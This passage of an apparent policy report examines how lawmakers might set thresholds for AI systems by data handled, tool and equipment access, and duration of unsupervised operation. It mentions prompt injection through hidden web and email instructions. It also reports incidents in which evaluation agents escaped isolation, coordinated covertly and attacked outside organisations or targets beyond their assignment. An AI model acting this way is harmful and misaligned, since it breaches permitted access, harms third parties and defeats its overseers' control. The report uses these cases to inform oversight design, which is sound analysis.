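| California, audits | Consumers whose sensitive data the business processed | 50,000 a year, plus the revenue test |
| Justice Department | People whose identifiers are included | More than 100,000 |
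| Justice Department | People whose health or financial data are included | More than 10,000 |
| Justice Department | People whose biometric data are included, or devices with precise location data | More than 1,000 |
| Justice Department | People whose genomes are included | More than 100 |

Privacy World's *Transferring U.S. Data Overseas* (2025) remarks that most readers would not call a thousand people "bulk". The thresholds make more sense as weights for sensitivity. The Justice Department in effect counts one genome as a thousand people's identifiers, while California counts one person's sensitive data as five people's ordinary data. A high weight for genomes is reasonable, since a genome also reveals something about relatives who never agreed to share theirs. But the Justice Department chose its thresholds to keep data from hostile governments, and they don't measure what an AI provider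 might do with the same data.

### More of the same harm, or a new kind

Any threshold based on volume assumes that harm depends on volume. In *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, McKenna and Hartzog (2026) distinguish two ways it can. Under "scale is more", a larger amount of an activity causes more of the same harm, though not necessarily in proportion. Under "scale is different", new kinds of effect appear only beyond a certain amount. In one of their examples, a population gets herd immunity once enough people are vaccinated, and reaching 80% of the necessary level does not give it 80% of the effect.

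Disclosures of customer data mostly increase in proportion to use. If an assistant sends one in every 100,000 emails to the wrong person, ten times as much mail leads to about ten times as many mistakes. Legislatures often set penalties in proportion to the number of victims. In *Regulating at Scale*, Ohm (2018) cites the penalty of $10,000 for each victim of illegal wiretapping, and objects that the power and harm of large online companies grow much faster than their size. McKenna and Hartzog agree, but think a better formula would still miss new kinds of harm.

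Profiling can produce such harms. The company hiQ, for example, collected public profiles from the networking site LinkedIn and told employers which of their staff were likely to leave. A provider that stored the mail of thousands of firms could go further by learning how people write in the months before they resign, then applying the pattern to someone whose mail it had never stored. McKenna and Hartzog, drawing on the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, stress that companies can use patterns found in a large collection against people outside it. Counting the people in the collection would miss those outside it.

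They also argue that training a frontier model is basically worthless until the dataset is enormous, which seems to favour a high threshold for training data. This is true of a model trained from scratch, but one firm's emails are more likely to be used to adapt a finished model, which takes far less data. A threshold high enough to match the original training run would miss that use.

McKenna and Hartzog argue from cases and examples, not measurements, and they don't show where a new harm begins. They concede that this is sometimes unclear until the harm has appeared. If harm rises steadily with volume, a threshold set somewhat too high or too low makes only a modest difference. If harm appears suddenly, the right threshold would be very valuable, but legislatures have little evidence for choosing it. McKenna and Hartzog therefore want lawmakers to act early and review their rules periodically.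 Lawmakers could also use the reviews to loosen a rule, because people sometimes adapt to a widespread technology in ways that reduce the harm.

### Two assistants for one mailbox

Suppose an insurance broker receives 60,000 emails a month from 40,000 people and is considering two products. A sorter would read each email of about 300 tokens once, forward it to the right department, and keep only a ten-token label. A case assistant would help staff with 500 disputed claims a month, each from a different person. Each claim has a 20,000-token file of 12 emails and attachments, including medical reports. The assistant would keep a copy of each file and reread all of it whenever an employee asked a question, which happens ten times a month for each claim.

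| Monthly count | Sorter | Case assistant | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40,000 | 500 | Sorter, by a factor of 80 |
| Records | 60,000 | 6,000 | Sorter, by a factor of 10 |
| Tokens read | 18 million | 100 million | Case assistant, by a factor of 5.6 |
| Tokens kept | 600,000 | 10 million | Case assistant, by a factor of 17 |

A leak from the sorter could expose one short message from each of a great many people. A leak from the case assistant could expose far fewer people but would reveal much more about each, and the assistant's stored files would be much more useful for profiling. Of the four counts, tokens kept is the best measure of profiling risk. To judge the risk of disclosure, a regulator would need to know both how many people are involved and how sensitive their data are.

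The number of tokens read is the least useful count because it depends heavily on engineering. If the case assistant searched each file and read only the relevant pages, the count might fall by 90%, but the assistant could still disclose the same files. Storing processed input saves computation but keeps data that the provider could otherwise have deleted, so a threshold for deployment compute would encourage it and a threshold for stored data would discourage it.

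The thresholds in existing law would rank these products by the number of people whose data they handle. Suppose that a Chinese company owns the provider, so the Justice Department's rule applies, and that 30% of the people who write to the broker mention their health. In its first month the sorter would handle health data on 12,000 people, which is above the threshold of 10,000. The case assistant would handle medical reports on at most 6,000 people in a year and stay below it. The rule would therefore restrict the sorter, which processes messages that might only mention a bad back, but not the case assistant, which stores medical reports.

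None of the four counts shows whether the provider trains on the broker's mail. A regulator would have to ask that separately, and ask again whenever the provider changed its terms.

### Why the data are hard to count

A cloud company that stores an encrypted mailbox without the key can see how large it is, but not how many people it concerns. AI models usually need readable text, so an AI provider could count the people in the data while its model processed it, unless the model ran in a sealed environment that even the provider could not inspect. The Justice Department counts encrypted and anonymised data like any other, so companies cannot avoid the rule by encrypting or anonymising their data, but somebody still has to establish what the encrypted files contain. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, also objected that the proposed wording could cover bulk personal data that was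 not sensitive.

Contracts against retention can also prevent a provider from counting its users over a year. A provider that promises to delete each message after answering it can still count tokens, which it needs for billing. But it can't tell that a sender in October also wrote in March unless it kept a record from March. The sorter's monthly counts of 40,000 people could mean a yearly total of 40,000, if the same customers write every month, or 480,000, if every month brings new ones. California's threshold of 250,000 lies in between. The provider could keep scrambled email addresses to remove duplicates, but it would then be retaining data about people whose messages it had promised to delete. The broker keeps the mailbox anyway, so it is better placed to count.

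If the assistant runs entirely on the user's own device, the provider receives no data and reports zero. That figure is accurate for the risk of profiling by the provider or theft from its servers. It understates the risk of disclosure, because an assistant on a laptop can email the wrong file as easily as one in a data centre. Requiring the device to report what the assistant has read would send the provider some of the information that local processing is meant to keep private.

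Thresholds that depend on sensitivity are also difficult to apply because emails are not labelled by sensitivity. To find out how many of the broker's customers mention their health, an employee or a model has to go through the messages, which creates a new list of people with medical problems. Even then, the categories are unreliable. An email that asks about parking at a cancer clinic contains no medical record, but it may reveal a diagnosis. McKenna and Hartzog consider it very difficult to classify data by risk, because anyone who holds several kinds of data can combine them.

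Sampling would reduce the intrusion. If the broker checked the messages of 600 randomly chosen senders and 30% of them mentioned their health, the margin of error would be about 3.7 percentage points. The total would be roughly 10,500 to 13,500 people, enough to show that the sorter exceeds the Justice Department's threshold. Sampling works worst for the rarest and most sensitive data. If 100 of the 40,000 senders had attached their genomes, a sample of 600 would include only one or two of them.

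A regulator could presume that data is sensitive based on the customer's line of business, without reading anyone's messages. Any assistant connected to a clinic's mailbox would count as handling health data. This is cruder than a count and would miss an insurance broker's medical reports unless the rule also listed insurance. But before connecting the assistant, the provider would know that the rule applied and could still decide what the assistant may read and keep.

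## Access to the internet and to physical equipment

The insurance broker's assistant could read every email in the mailbox and still do little damage if it had no way to send, pay for or delete anything. Its abilities depend on its tools, which are the functions a model can call to look something up or change something outside itself. A regulator could therefore base a threshold on what a system can access, such as the public internet, customers' accounts or machinery.

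### The same model with different tools

According to Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, an agent's model determines how prone it is to misbehave, and its tools determine whether that tendency turns into a harmful action. Agents already in use have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, which they could do only because they had the tools for it. An agent that reads the open web is also more likely to come across hidden instructions like those in the fraudster's email.

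Suppose an assistant opens 2 million web pages a day, and one page in 10,000 contains hidden instructions that it follows. It then goes wrong 200 times a day. That number, its training compute and its number of users are the same whatever tools it has, but the possible harm differs. If the assistant can only answer questions, it gives 200 bad answers. If it can send email, there may be 200 leaks. If it can also make one purchase each time, it can lose up to 10,000 euros a day with a spending limit of 50 euros per purchase, and up to a million with a limit of 5,000 euros.

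### Six grades of internet access

"Internet access" is too broad to serve as a legal trigger. No AI law discussed so far divides it into grades, but a workable scale might have six.

| Grade | Example | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Reading stored pages | Searching a copy of the web saved last month | Errors from old or false pages |
| Reading live pages | Opening a link that a user pastes in | Manipulation by text that someone has just published |
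| Sending data | Emailing, posting or filling in a form | Leaks, and messages to strangers |
| Logging in | Working in a customer's mailbox or payroll | Acting in someone's name, and changing or deleting records |
| Spending money | Booking a flight or moving cryptocurrency | Losses that may be irreversible |
| Running code on other machines | Installing software on a rented server | Attacks on other computers, and work that goes on after the user has logged off |

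An AI system that can read live web pages may also be able to send data out, because opening a page requires sending the website a request, and that request can carry data. A provider that wants a read-only system therefore has to control which addresses the system can contact. A law that exempted all "read-only" access would exempt some systems that can leak a customer's files.

Lower grades of access can also combine to give a higher one. An agent with a login and a payment card may be able to rent a server, even if nobody gave it a tool for running code on other machines. Stein gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive through a tool made for that purpose, through a browser if it has the password, or by running code if it has an access token. A regulator who looked only for file-storage tools would miss two of these three routes.

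Some grades need finer divisions. For payments, Stein uses a five-point scale: no payment function, reading payment information, creating a payment request, paying through another company such as PayPal, and paying directly, as on a blockchain. Separating the last two is useful because a payment company can sometimes stop or reverse a transfer. The scale leaves out the amount, which is probably the easiest thing to limit. In the example of the 200 purchases, the amount made a hundredfold difference to the loss.

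### Three grades of control over equipment

A system that works with physical equipment can advise an operator, issue commands that need approval, or control the equipment directly. At a waterworks, a model might recommend more chlorine and leave an engineer to adjust the pump. It might prepare the command for her to approve, which protects the public only to the extent that she checks it. Or it might send the command to the pump without waiting for approval.

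A grade for how directly an AI system controls equipment means little unless it is considered together with the type of equipment. A system that directly controls the blinds in an office is less dangerous than one that only advises on the use of chlorine. A threshold would need a second measure, such as the equipment's speed or force, the quantity of a dangerous substance, or the number of people who depend on the service.

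Vehicle law already classifies some systems by both what they control and how long they operate without human input. UN Regulation No. 157, an international standard for approving cars, covers automated lane keeping systems. Under its definition, the driver switches the system on, and it then keeps the car in its lane by controlling the car's sideways and forward movement for extended periods without further driver input. The definition does not depend on how the system was built or trained. A system that helps while the driver has to keep steering falls outside the definition.

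The regulation also limits physical danger by capping speed. The original 2020 version allowed these systems only up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the maximum to 130 km/h. The car must also record when the system was switched on or off and when it asked the driver to take over, so that investigators can tell whether a person or the software was driving. A regulator of AI agents could borrow all of this except the approval procedure. Authorities approve a type of car before anyone buys it, when its software and brakes are already combined, but a customer can connect a general-purpose agent to a thermostat and later to a lathe.

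The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation takes a narrower approach, under which software can count as a safety component if it performs a safety function and its failure would endanger people. A program that stops a press when a hand gets too close would qualify, but an agent that only decides when to run the press in normal operation would not, even though it starts the machine.

### Tools in the EU's AI rules

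The EU AI Act mentions access, but not as a threshold. In *Annex XIII*, "the tools it has access to" comes at the end of point (e), a criterion about benchmarks and evaluations of a model's capabilities, so tools seem to matter as evidence of what the model can do. *Recital 111* instead lists tools as a separate factor, alongside the number of users. The difference would matter for a mediocre model that thousands of companies had connected to their payment systems, because it would score low on capability and high on access.

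Neither text defines when a model has access to a tool. Whoever builds the system around a model connects the tools, so the same model may have no tools in one product and forty in another. The Commission would get different answers depending on whether it looked at the provider's own products, the most permissive deployment or typical use.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is more precise. Its final text, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, separates a model's capabilities from its affordances, which are roughly what its configuration and surroundings allow it to do. The code lists the ability to use tools or control physical systems as a capability, while its affordances include access to tools, computing power or physical systems (including critical infrastructure), the level of human oversight and the number of users. A model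 that can steer a robotic arm in a test but has never been connected to one has the capability without the affordance.

The code also comes close to using access as a trigger. Providers that sign it agree to run extra, lighter evaluations at suitable points in a model's life, which they may define by affordances, user access or inference compute, among other things. For example, a provider could commit to testing a model again before giving it a browser. In full evaluations, providers must give the model tools equivalent to those it is expected to have in use, so testing it without tools isn't enough if the product will be an agent.

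But each provider chooses its own trigger points, and the code is voluntary. The chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and its chairs expected about 5 to 15 such providers. They have to consider the systems around their models only as far as those systems are reasonably foreseeable. A robotics company that builds on someone else's model has no duties under the chapter, and neither does the developer of a small model with very broad access.

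### How many tools agents have

The best data on tools come from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024 for connecting AI systems to tools. Under MCP, a program called a server offers one or more tools that an agent can call. *Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* (2025) cited a directory of more than 8,000 open-source servers in August 2025.

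Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, made a much larger count. He searched the software site GitHub and a registry of servers, and found 73,338 candidate servers from November 2024 to February 2026. He then removed documentation and unrelated code with the help of a language model, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. A language model sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or act on something outside the agent. Human experts who sorted samples of 100 agreed with it 81% of the time.

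| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Reads data | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Analyses data | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Acts | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| General-purpose, such as a browser (overlaps with the rows above) | 14.3% | 45.4% |

Tools that take actions rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. The number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Most tools are for software development, and Stein found fairly few for high-stakes work, though these include tools for navigating drones and managing medication.

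The download figures are a rough guide to use. They cover 3,854 servers, about a fifth of the total. A download shows that someone installed a server, not that an agent called it, and Stein counts each installation as one use of each of its tools. If a server has nine tools for reading files and one for deleting them, each installation counts as a use of the deletion tool, even if the agent never deletes anything. The figures also leave out servers that run remotely and most of the connectors built into chatbots. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

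A regulator could use such data to notice when agents start to handle money, but a threshold based on the number of tools would be a mistake. One browser gives an agent wider access than a hundred tools that each look up one kind of record. Companies could get below the threshold by replacing many narrow tools with one general tool, which would make their agents harder to supervise. Stein also expects tool counts to become useless if agents write their own tools as they need them. In February 2026, 62% of new servers already showed signs that AI had helped write them.

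Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, studied products rather than tools. They chose 30 widely used agents from 95 candidates and recorded 45 pieces of information about each, using public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with the companies. Only four companies sent substantive comments. Of the 30 agents, 20 support MCP. The researchers found documentation that agents run in a closed-off environment, known as sandboxing, for only nine. Others may use sandboxing without documenting it, and the researchers did not test any agent's behaviour. Because the index includes only products that can act, it can't be used to estimate what share of all AI products can.

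Website owners are no better able to count agents. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents publish stable identifiers and network addresses that let a site recognise them, while six appear to sites as an ordinary Chrome browser. A bank or shop that wanted to report how many agents had logged in would therefore have to guess.

### Declared, configured and actual access

All these figures describe access indirectly. Declared access is what a company says its system can reach. Configured access is what the system's settings, passwords and network rules are meant to allow. Actual access is everything the system can reach, including through routes that nobody meant to leave open. The agent index mostly records declared access. Downloads are weak evidence of configured access.

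Configuration files are better evidence. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unapproved agents on employees' computers, notes that these files show which agents are installed and set up, even when none is running. The detector evaluated in the study still missed servers set up for a single project, because it read only the files in the user's profile. The files can also understate access. A server that runs on someone's computer has the permissions of that person's account, so a tool listed as a note-taker may be able to open payroll records. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes changing an agent's configuration, so an attacker may alter the settings after a company has reported them.

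An incident in July 2026 showed how far the three can diverge. OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with agents that were supposed to be isolated. According to an August report by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so for a week it was wrong about what they could reach.

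Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April. The evaluations were misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A careful reading of the settings might have revealed that they differed from what the evaluators intended. It is less clear that reading the settings would have been enough in OpenAI's case.

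In September, the UK AI Security Institute published evidence from a simulation. The Next Web reported that the institute had tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. A provider therefore can't reduce a system's access just by telling the model what is out of bounds.

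These cases involved strong models working on hacking tasks, so they are a poor guide to how often an office assistant gets out of its permitted area. Nobody has published the number of similar evaluations in which isolation held. But the companies had strong incentives and ample expertise to get isolation right, and a threshold based on declared access would have put their agents in the lowest grade, or below it. Configured access is a better basis for a trigger, because a company can report it before launch and an auditor can inspect it. A claim of isolation, which would exempt a system, should count only after someone has tested it by trying to get out.

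### When the customer connects the tools

Suppose a developer sells access to a model, a software company builds an agent platform on it, and a water company connects the platform to its mailbox, its bank account and its pumps. The developer knows what the model can do and the software company knows which connectors it offers, but only the water company knows that one of those connectors controls its pumps. Staufer and colleagues describe this kind of agent as a joint product in which the platform can't foresee every use and the business can't inspect the model. Platforms leave much of the protection to the customer. Seven of the 13 business platforms in the index describe options for setting up safeguards but no sandboxing.

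The AI Act gives most duties for a high-risk system to its provider, but a customer can become the provider. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) takes companies through the tests in Article 25. One test is whether they have substantially modified the system, which the Act defines as making a change that the original provider did not foresee or plan in its assessment. Adding a pump may not meet this test, because a provider that advertises connections to anything has arguably foreseen a pump. Under another test, the water company becomes the provider if it turns a general-purpose agent into a safety component of the water supply, because this changes the system's purpose to a high-risk one. Connecting the bank account would probably not have this effect.

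Under the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), developers and the organisations that operate a system should both make sure that it has only the permissions it needs and that someone has assessed the risks. Sharing the duty avoids a gap in the rules, but each company may assume that the other has carried it out.

A threshold could instead be based on credentials. Whoever supplies the password, payment card or control link would have to report that grade of access, since they are the first to know about it. The platform would record which grades each customer switches on. It can already do some of this, because a model can use a tool only if its input includes the tool's name and description, and a provider that hosts the model can search for these. But these may not make clear what the tool does, since a tool called "update setting" could rename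 a file or open a valve. If the customer runs a downloaded model on its own machines, nobody else can see them at all.

Under this division, access would be easier to determine early than user numbers. A provider knows before release which tools it has built in, and a customer knows in advance whether it will connect the system to equipment such as a pump.

### Hiring someone to do it

An agent without a robot can still change the physical world by paying a person to act for it. Stein's categories, which follow a US government taxonomy, put robotic arms and laboratory equipment under "physical extensions" and phone calls under "human interaction". An agent that phones a locksmith to get a door opened is therefore in the same category as one that phones a restaurant to ask when it closes.

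There is a case for counting a locksmith who opens a door at an AI agent's request as a physical effector. The result is the same as if the agent had opened an electronic lock itself, and a company could avoid a rule on direct control by replacing the lock with a hired person. But almost every agent that can send a message can ask someone to do something. If such requests counted, a threshold for physical access would cover any assistant with an email account and would no longer single out the systems that run machinery.

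One way to distinguish buying a service from controlling equipment is to ask whether a person who understands the task can stop it before it has an effect. A locksmith hired by an agent, for example, can refuse the job, ask for proof of address or call the police. Similarly, if an agent orders an experiment from a commercial laboratory and a scientist there reads the order and decides whether to carry it out, the agent has bought a service, which counts as spending money. If the laboratory's software passes the order straight to its robots, the agent is controlling equipment directly, even though another company owns it.

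The test works badly when an agent divides a job among several people. One person copies a key, another collects a parcel from the flat, and neither knows enough to object. They also may not know who is hiring them. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents in their index had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. A rule could leave hired people out of the definition of a physical effector and still require agents to identify themselves when they hire someone. Businesses that handle dangerous goods, such as pharmacies and suppliers of laboratory materials, could then ask who is behind an order before filling it.

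## Operation without human supervision

A third party, such as a locksmith, can stop an agent's plan only if the plan requires their help. The user or employee running the agent is best placed to stop most of what it does, provided they are watching. A regulator could therefore base a threshold on how long a system works before someone checks it. This could mean any of three durations, and the same product can have a long duration by one measure and a short one by another.

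### Capability, permission and practice

Capability is how long a system can work alone before it fails or gets stuck. Permission is how long its settings and its owner's rules let it work alone. Practice is how long it actually works alone.

Suppose a shop buys an agent that could handle customer complaints for a whole day without help. The shop sets it to stop for approval before each refund, or about every ten minutes. One busy Saturday, the employee in charge switches the approvals off and the agent runs for six hours. The agent was capable of working unsupervised for a day both before and after the change. The time it was permitted to do so went from about ten minutes to unlimited, and in practice it worked unsupervised for six hours that Saturday.

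A developer can test before release whether a system is capable of operating without supervision. Whoever configures the system knows before it starts whether it is permitted to do so. How it operates in practice can be known only afterwards, from the logs. A threshold based on capability would cover a shop's refund agent even in weeks when an employee approved every refund, while one based on permission would apply from the day the agent was allowed to issue refunds without approval.

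### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's time horizon, the best-known figure for how long AI systems can work, measures capability. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and estimates the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the specific number literally. The estimate is one of the last within the range that METR's tasks could measure. When METR added a stronger model in May, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.,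 2026) presented a new round of METR's evaluations. The new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). One of these was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

The time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that it is not how long agents can act on their own. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent that is four times as fast finishes a 12-hour task in three hours. The tests also involve no supervisor. METR (2026) explained in a January note on the method's limits that none of the tasks includes repeated interaction with a person, so the results can't show how much feedback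 an agent would need on a long project. A model's time horizon also doesn't depend on how customers use it, so it would be the same 12 hours for a bank that approves every step and a hobbyist who lets the model run overnight.

Even as a measure of capability, a model's time horizon (the length of task it can complete at a given success rate) is hard to turn into a threshold. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Thresholds of 5 and 25 minutes would therefore cover nearly the same models. Real work is also messier than test tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff to estimate the length of task that agents complete successfully 80% of the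 time. His estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, compared with several hours in extrapolations from METR's tests. The OpenAI estimate includes his own upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests.

### Scales of autonomy

Permission has no agreed unit, so researchers describe it with scales, an approach older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales to a ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea work and to SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines levels of driving automation.

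*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out the most influential autonomy scale for AI agents so far. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user's involvement, and bases the levels on the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request |
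| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is blocked or needs consent |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or shut it off |

Feng and colleagues treat the level as something the developer chooses. A very capable agent can be at a low level if it has to consult its user before each action, while a simple program that does sums in the background without supervision can be at a high one. They propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given setting. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it behaves, and the body would run its own tests. Giving the agent a new tool would invalidate the certificate.

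Two schemes from 2026 build on these levels. The TrustX framework uses them to sort a company's own agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* uses them to decide where in a workflow to put checkpoints. It also separates who must approve an action from whether anyone can undo it, since approval doesn't make a payment reversible. Osmani's scale for programmers, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, adds a separate axis for how many agents one person runs at a time. At the top of that axis, software assigns the work and the person steps in only when something fails.

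The scales use the same terms differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the levels of Feng and colleagues with an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues. The earlier scale describes the AI's role, which is consultant at level 2 and collaborator at level 3, while the newer one describes the user's role, which is collaborator at level 2 and consultant at level 3. A law that placed duties on "level 3 agents" would have to specify which scale it used.

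### One product, three grades

A scale can support a threshold only if two assessors would usually give the same product the same grade. Feng and colleagues do not report testing this, and their paper gives reasons to expect that assessors would disagree.

The shop's agent could instead be set to pay refunds of up to 100 euros by itself and ask an employee to approve larger ones. The employee could also open any case, edit it or take it over.

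| What the assessor relies on | Grade |
|---|---|
| The employee can take over any case at any time | 2 |
| The agent asks for consent only to large refunds | 4 |
| The agent passed a test on small refunds with no help | 5 |

The first two assessors read the description of the levels correctly but disagree because the product has features of two levels, as many products will. The third follows a test that Feng and colleagues sketch, in which an agent first works without help and counts as level 5 if it succeeds often enough. If it fails, the tester gives it more help each round until it passes. This test finds the least help an agent needs, which depends mostly on its capability, although the definition was meant to leave capability out. The grade also depends on the tasks, since the same agent might need help with harder complaints and come out at level 3.

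Assessors would agree more often on narrow questions about permission, such as whether the agent can pay someone without consent, up to what amount, and whether it can delete a customer's records. A company can answer these from the agent's settings before launch, without assigning the agent an overall level of autonomy.

### How long agents work alone in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest published study of how independently AI agents work in practice. It covers Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, and nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. For Claude Code, Anthropic measured the length of each turn, which lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

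The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. A threshold of 30 minutes would thus have covered only a very small but growing part of the product's use.

Users also changed how they supervised as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that they may also have taken on harder tasks that needed more correction. Software is also easier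 to check than most work, because a programmer can run it and see whether it fails.

In the sample of other companies' agents, 73% of actions seemed to have a person involved in some way. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. A Claude model classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none, so Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds. Only 0.8% of actions in the sample, about 8,000, seemed irreversible.

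Anthropic concludes that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. Its evidence includes the steady growth of the longest turns, which didn't jump with each new model, and the gap between these 45-minute turns and the time horizon of nearly five hours that METR had estimated for Claude Opus 4.5, though Anthropic says the two aren't directly comparable. Another possible explanation for the gap, based on Naam's figures, is that agents become unreliable on real tasks longer than about a quarter of an hour, in which case users are right to check early.

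OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) looked at interventions instead of durations. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge tasks that its researchers had given to coding agents, and excluded those with an uncertain outcome. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. The report's November update estimates that agents succeeded without help on 13% of tasks of this length in March and 35% in October. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

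An intervention is evidence that someone was paying attention, but a researcher who doesn't intervene may have read every line and found nothing to correct, or may not have been watching. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

### Three ways to measure supervision

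Regulators could turn these studies into three metrics.

Time between human inputs is how long an agent works between one message, approval or correction and the next. Anthropic's turns are close to this. A drawback of the metric is that it depends on the model's speed. Anthropic offers a mode in which one of its models writes two and a half times as fast, so a 45-minute turn spent entirely on writing would shrink to 18 minutes, even though it would contain the same amount of unchecked work. A limit on the number of actions between inputs would avoid this problem.

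The share of consequential actions reviewed before they take effect is closer to what a regulator cares about. Measuring it requires a list of consequential actions, such as payments above a set amount, deletions, messages to strangers and commands to machinery. The list could build on the grades of tool access. It would have to be fixed in advance because, as Feng and colleagues warn, an agent may not reliably recognise which of its own actions are consequential.

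Agents per supervisor is the number of agents running at once divided by the number of people on duty who can stop them. By mid-October, over two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once and more than 10% ran at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's September count included subagents, which an agent starts by itself, so 16 agents may be working on parts of one job or on 16 unrelated jobs, which are much harder to follow.

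| Metric | Who can measure it | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Time between human inputs | The agent's developer or the customer, from logs | A faster model shortens it, and any keystroke resets it |
| Share of consequential actions reviewed first | Whoever runs the approval system | A click counts as much as a careful check |
| Agents per supervisor | The supervisor's employer | Subagents raise it, and the difficulty of the work doesn't |

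Customers can often report how their agents are supervised better than the developer of the underlying model can. Anthropic, for example, can't reliably link requests from one customer's agent into a session, and it can't see whether an employee reviews the result later. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* measured turns outside Anthropic from Claude Code's usage records.

### Six hundred approvals an hour

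Suppose the shop grows and runs 20 agents, each of which proposes 30 refunds an hour. One employee has to approve them all. That makes 600 approvals an hour, or one every six seconds with no breaks:

Seconds per review = 3,600 × supervisors ÷ (agents × reviews per agent per hour)

Suppose an employee must approve every refund an AI system proposes, and a new one appears every six seconds. No refund goes out without her consent, but at an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, she can read only 24 words before the next one appears. If a proper check of the complaint and the order takes a minute, she can check 60 of the 600 refunds that arrive each hour and approve the rest unchecked, or she can glance at each one. If one refund in a hundred is wrong, six wrong ones reach her every hour, and checking a random tenth would catch fewer than one of them on average.

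The shop could instead have her approve only refunds above 100 euros. Say there are 30 of these an hour across all the agents.

| | Approves every refund | Approves refunds above 100 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between human inputs, per agent | 2 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Share of large refunds reviewed first | 100% | 100% |
| Agents per supervisor | 20 | 20 |
| Time available for each review | 6 seconds | 2 minutes |

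The second arrangement provides better supervision of the refunds that matter most, but none of the three metrics shows this. Two are the same for both arrangements, and the third, the time between inputs, makes the first arrangement look twenty times as strict. Only the time available for each review reflects the difference.

Under the second arrangement, no one reviews the other 570 refunds, and at the same error rate between five and six of them are wrong every hour. The limit keeps the resulting loss below 600 euros an hour, provided the agents can't split one large refund into several small ones.

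Feng and colleagues make a related point about tests of dangerous abilities. They argue that an agent that needs only one simple approval to earn money by itself is about as risky as one that needs none.

### Permits for driverless cars

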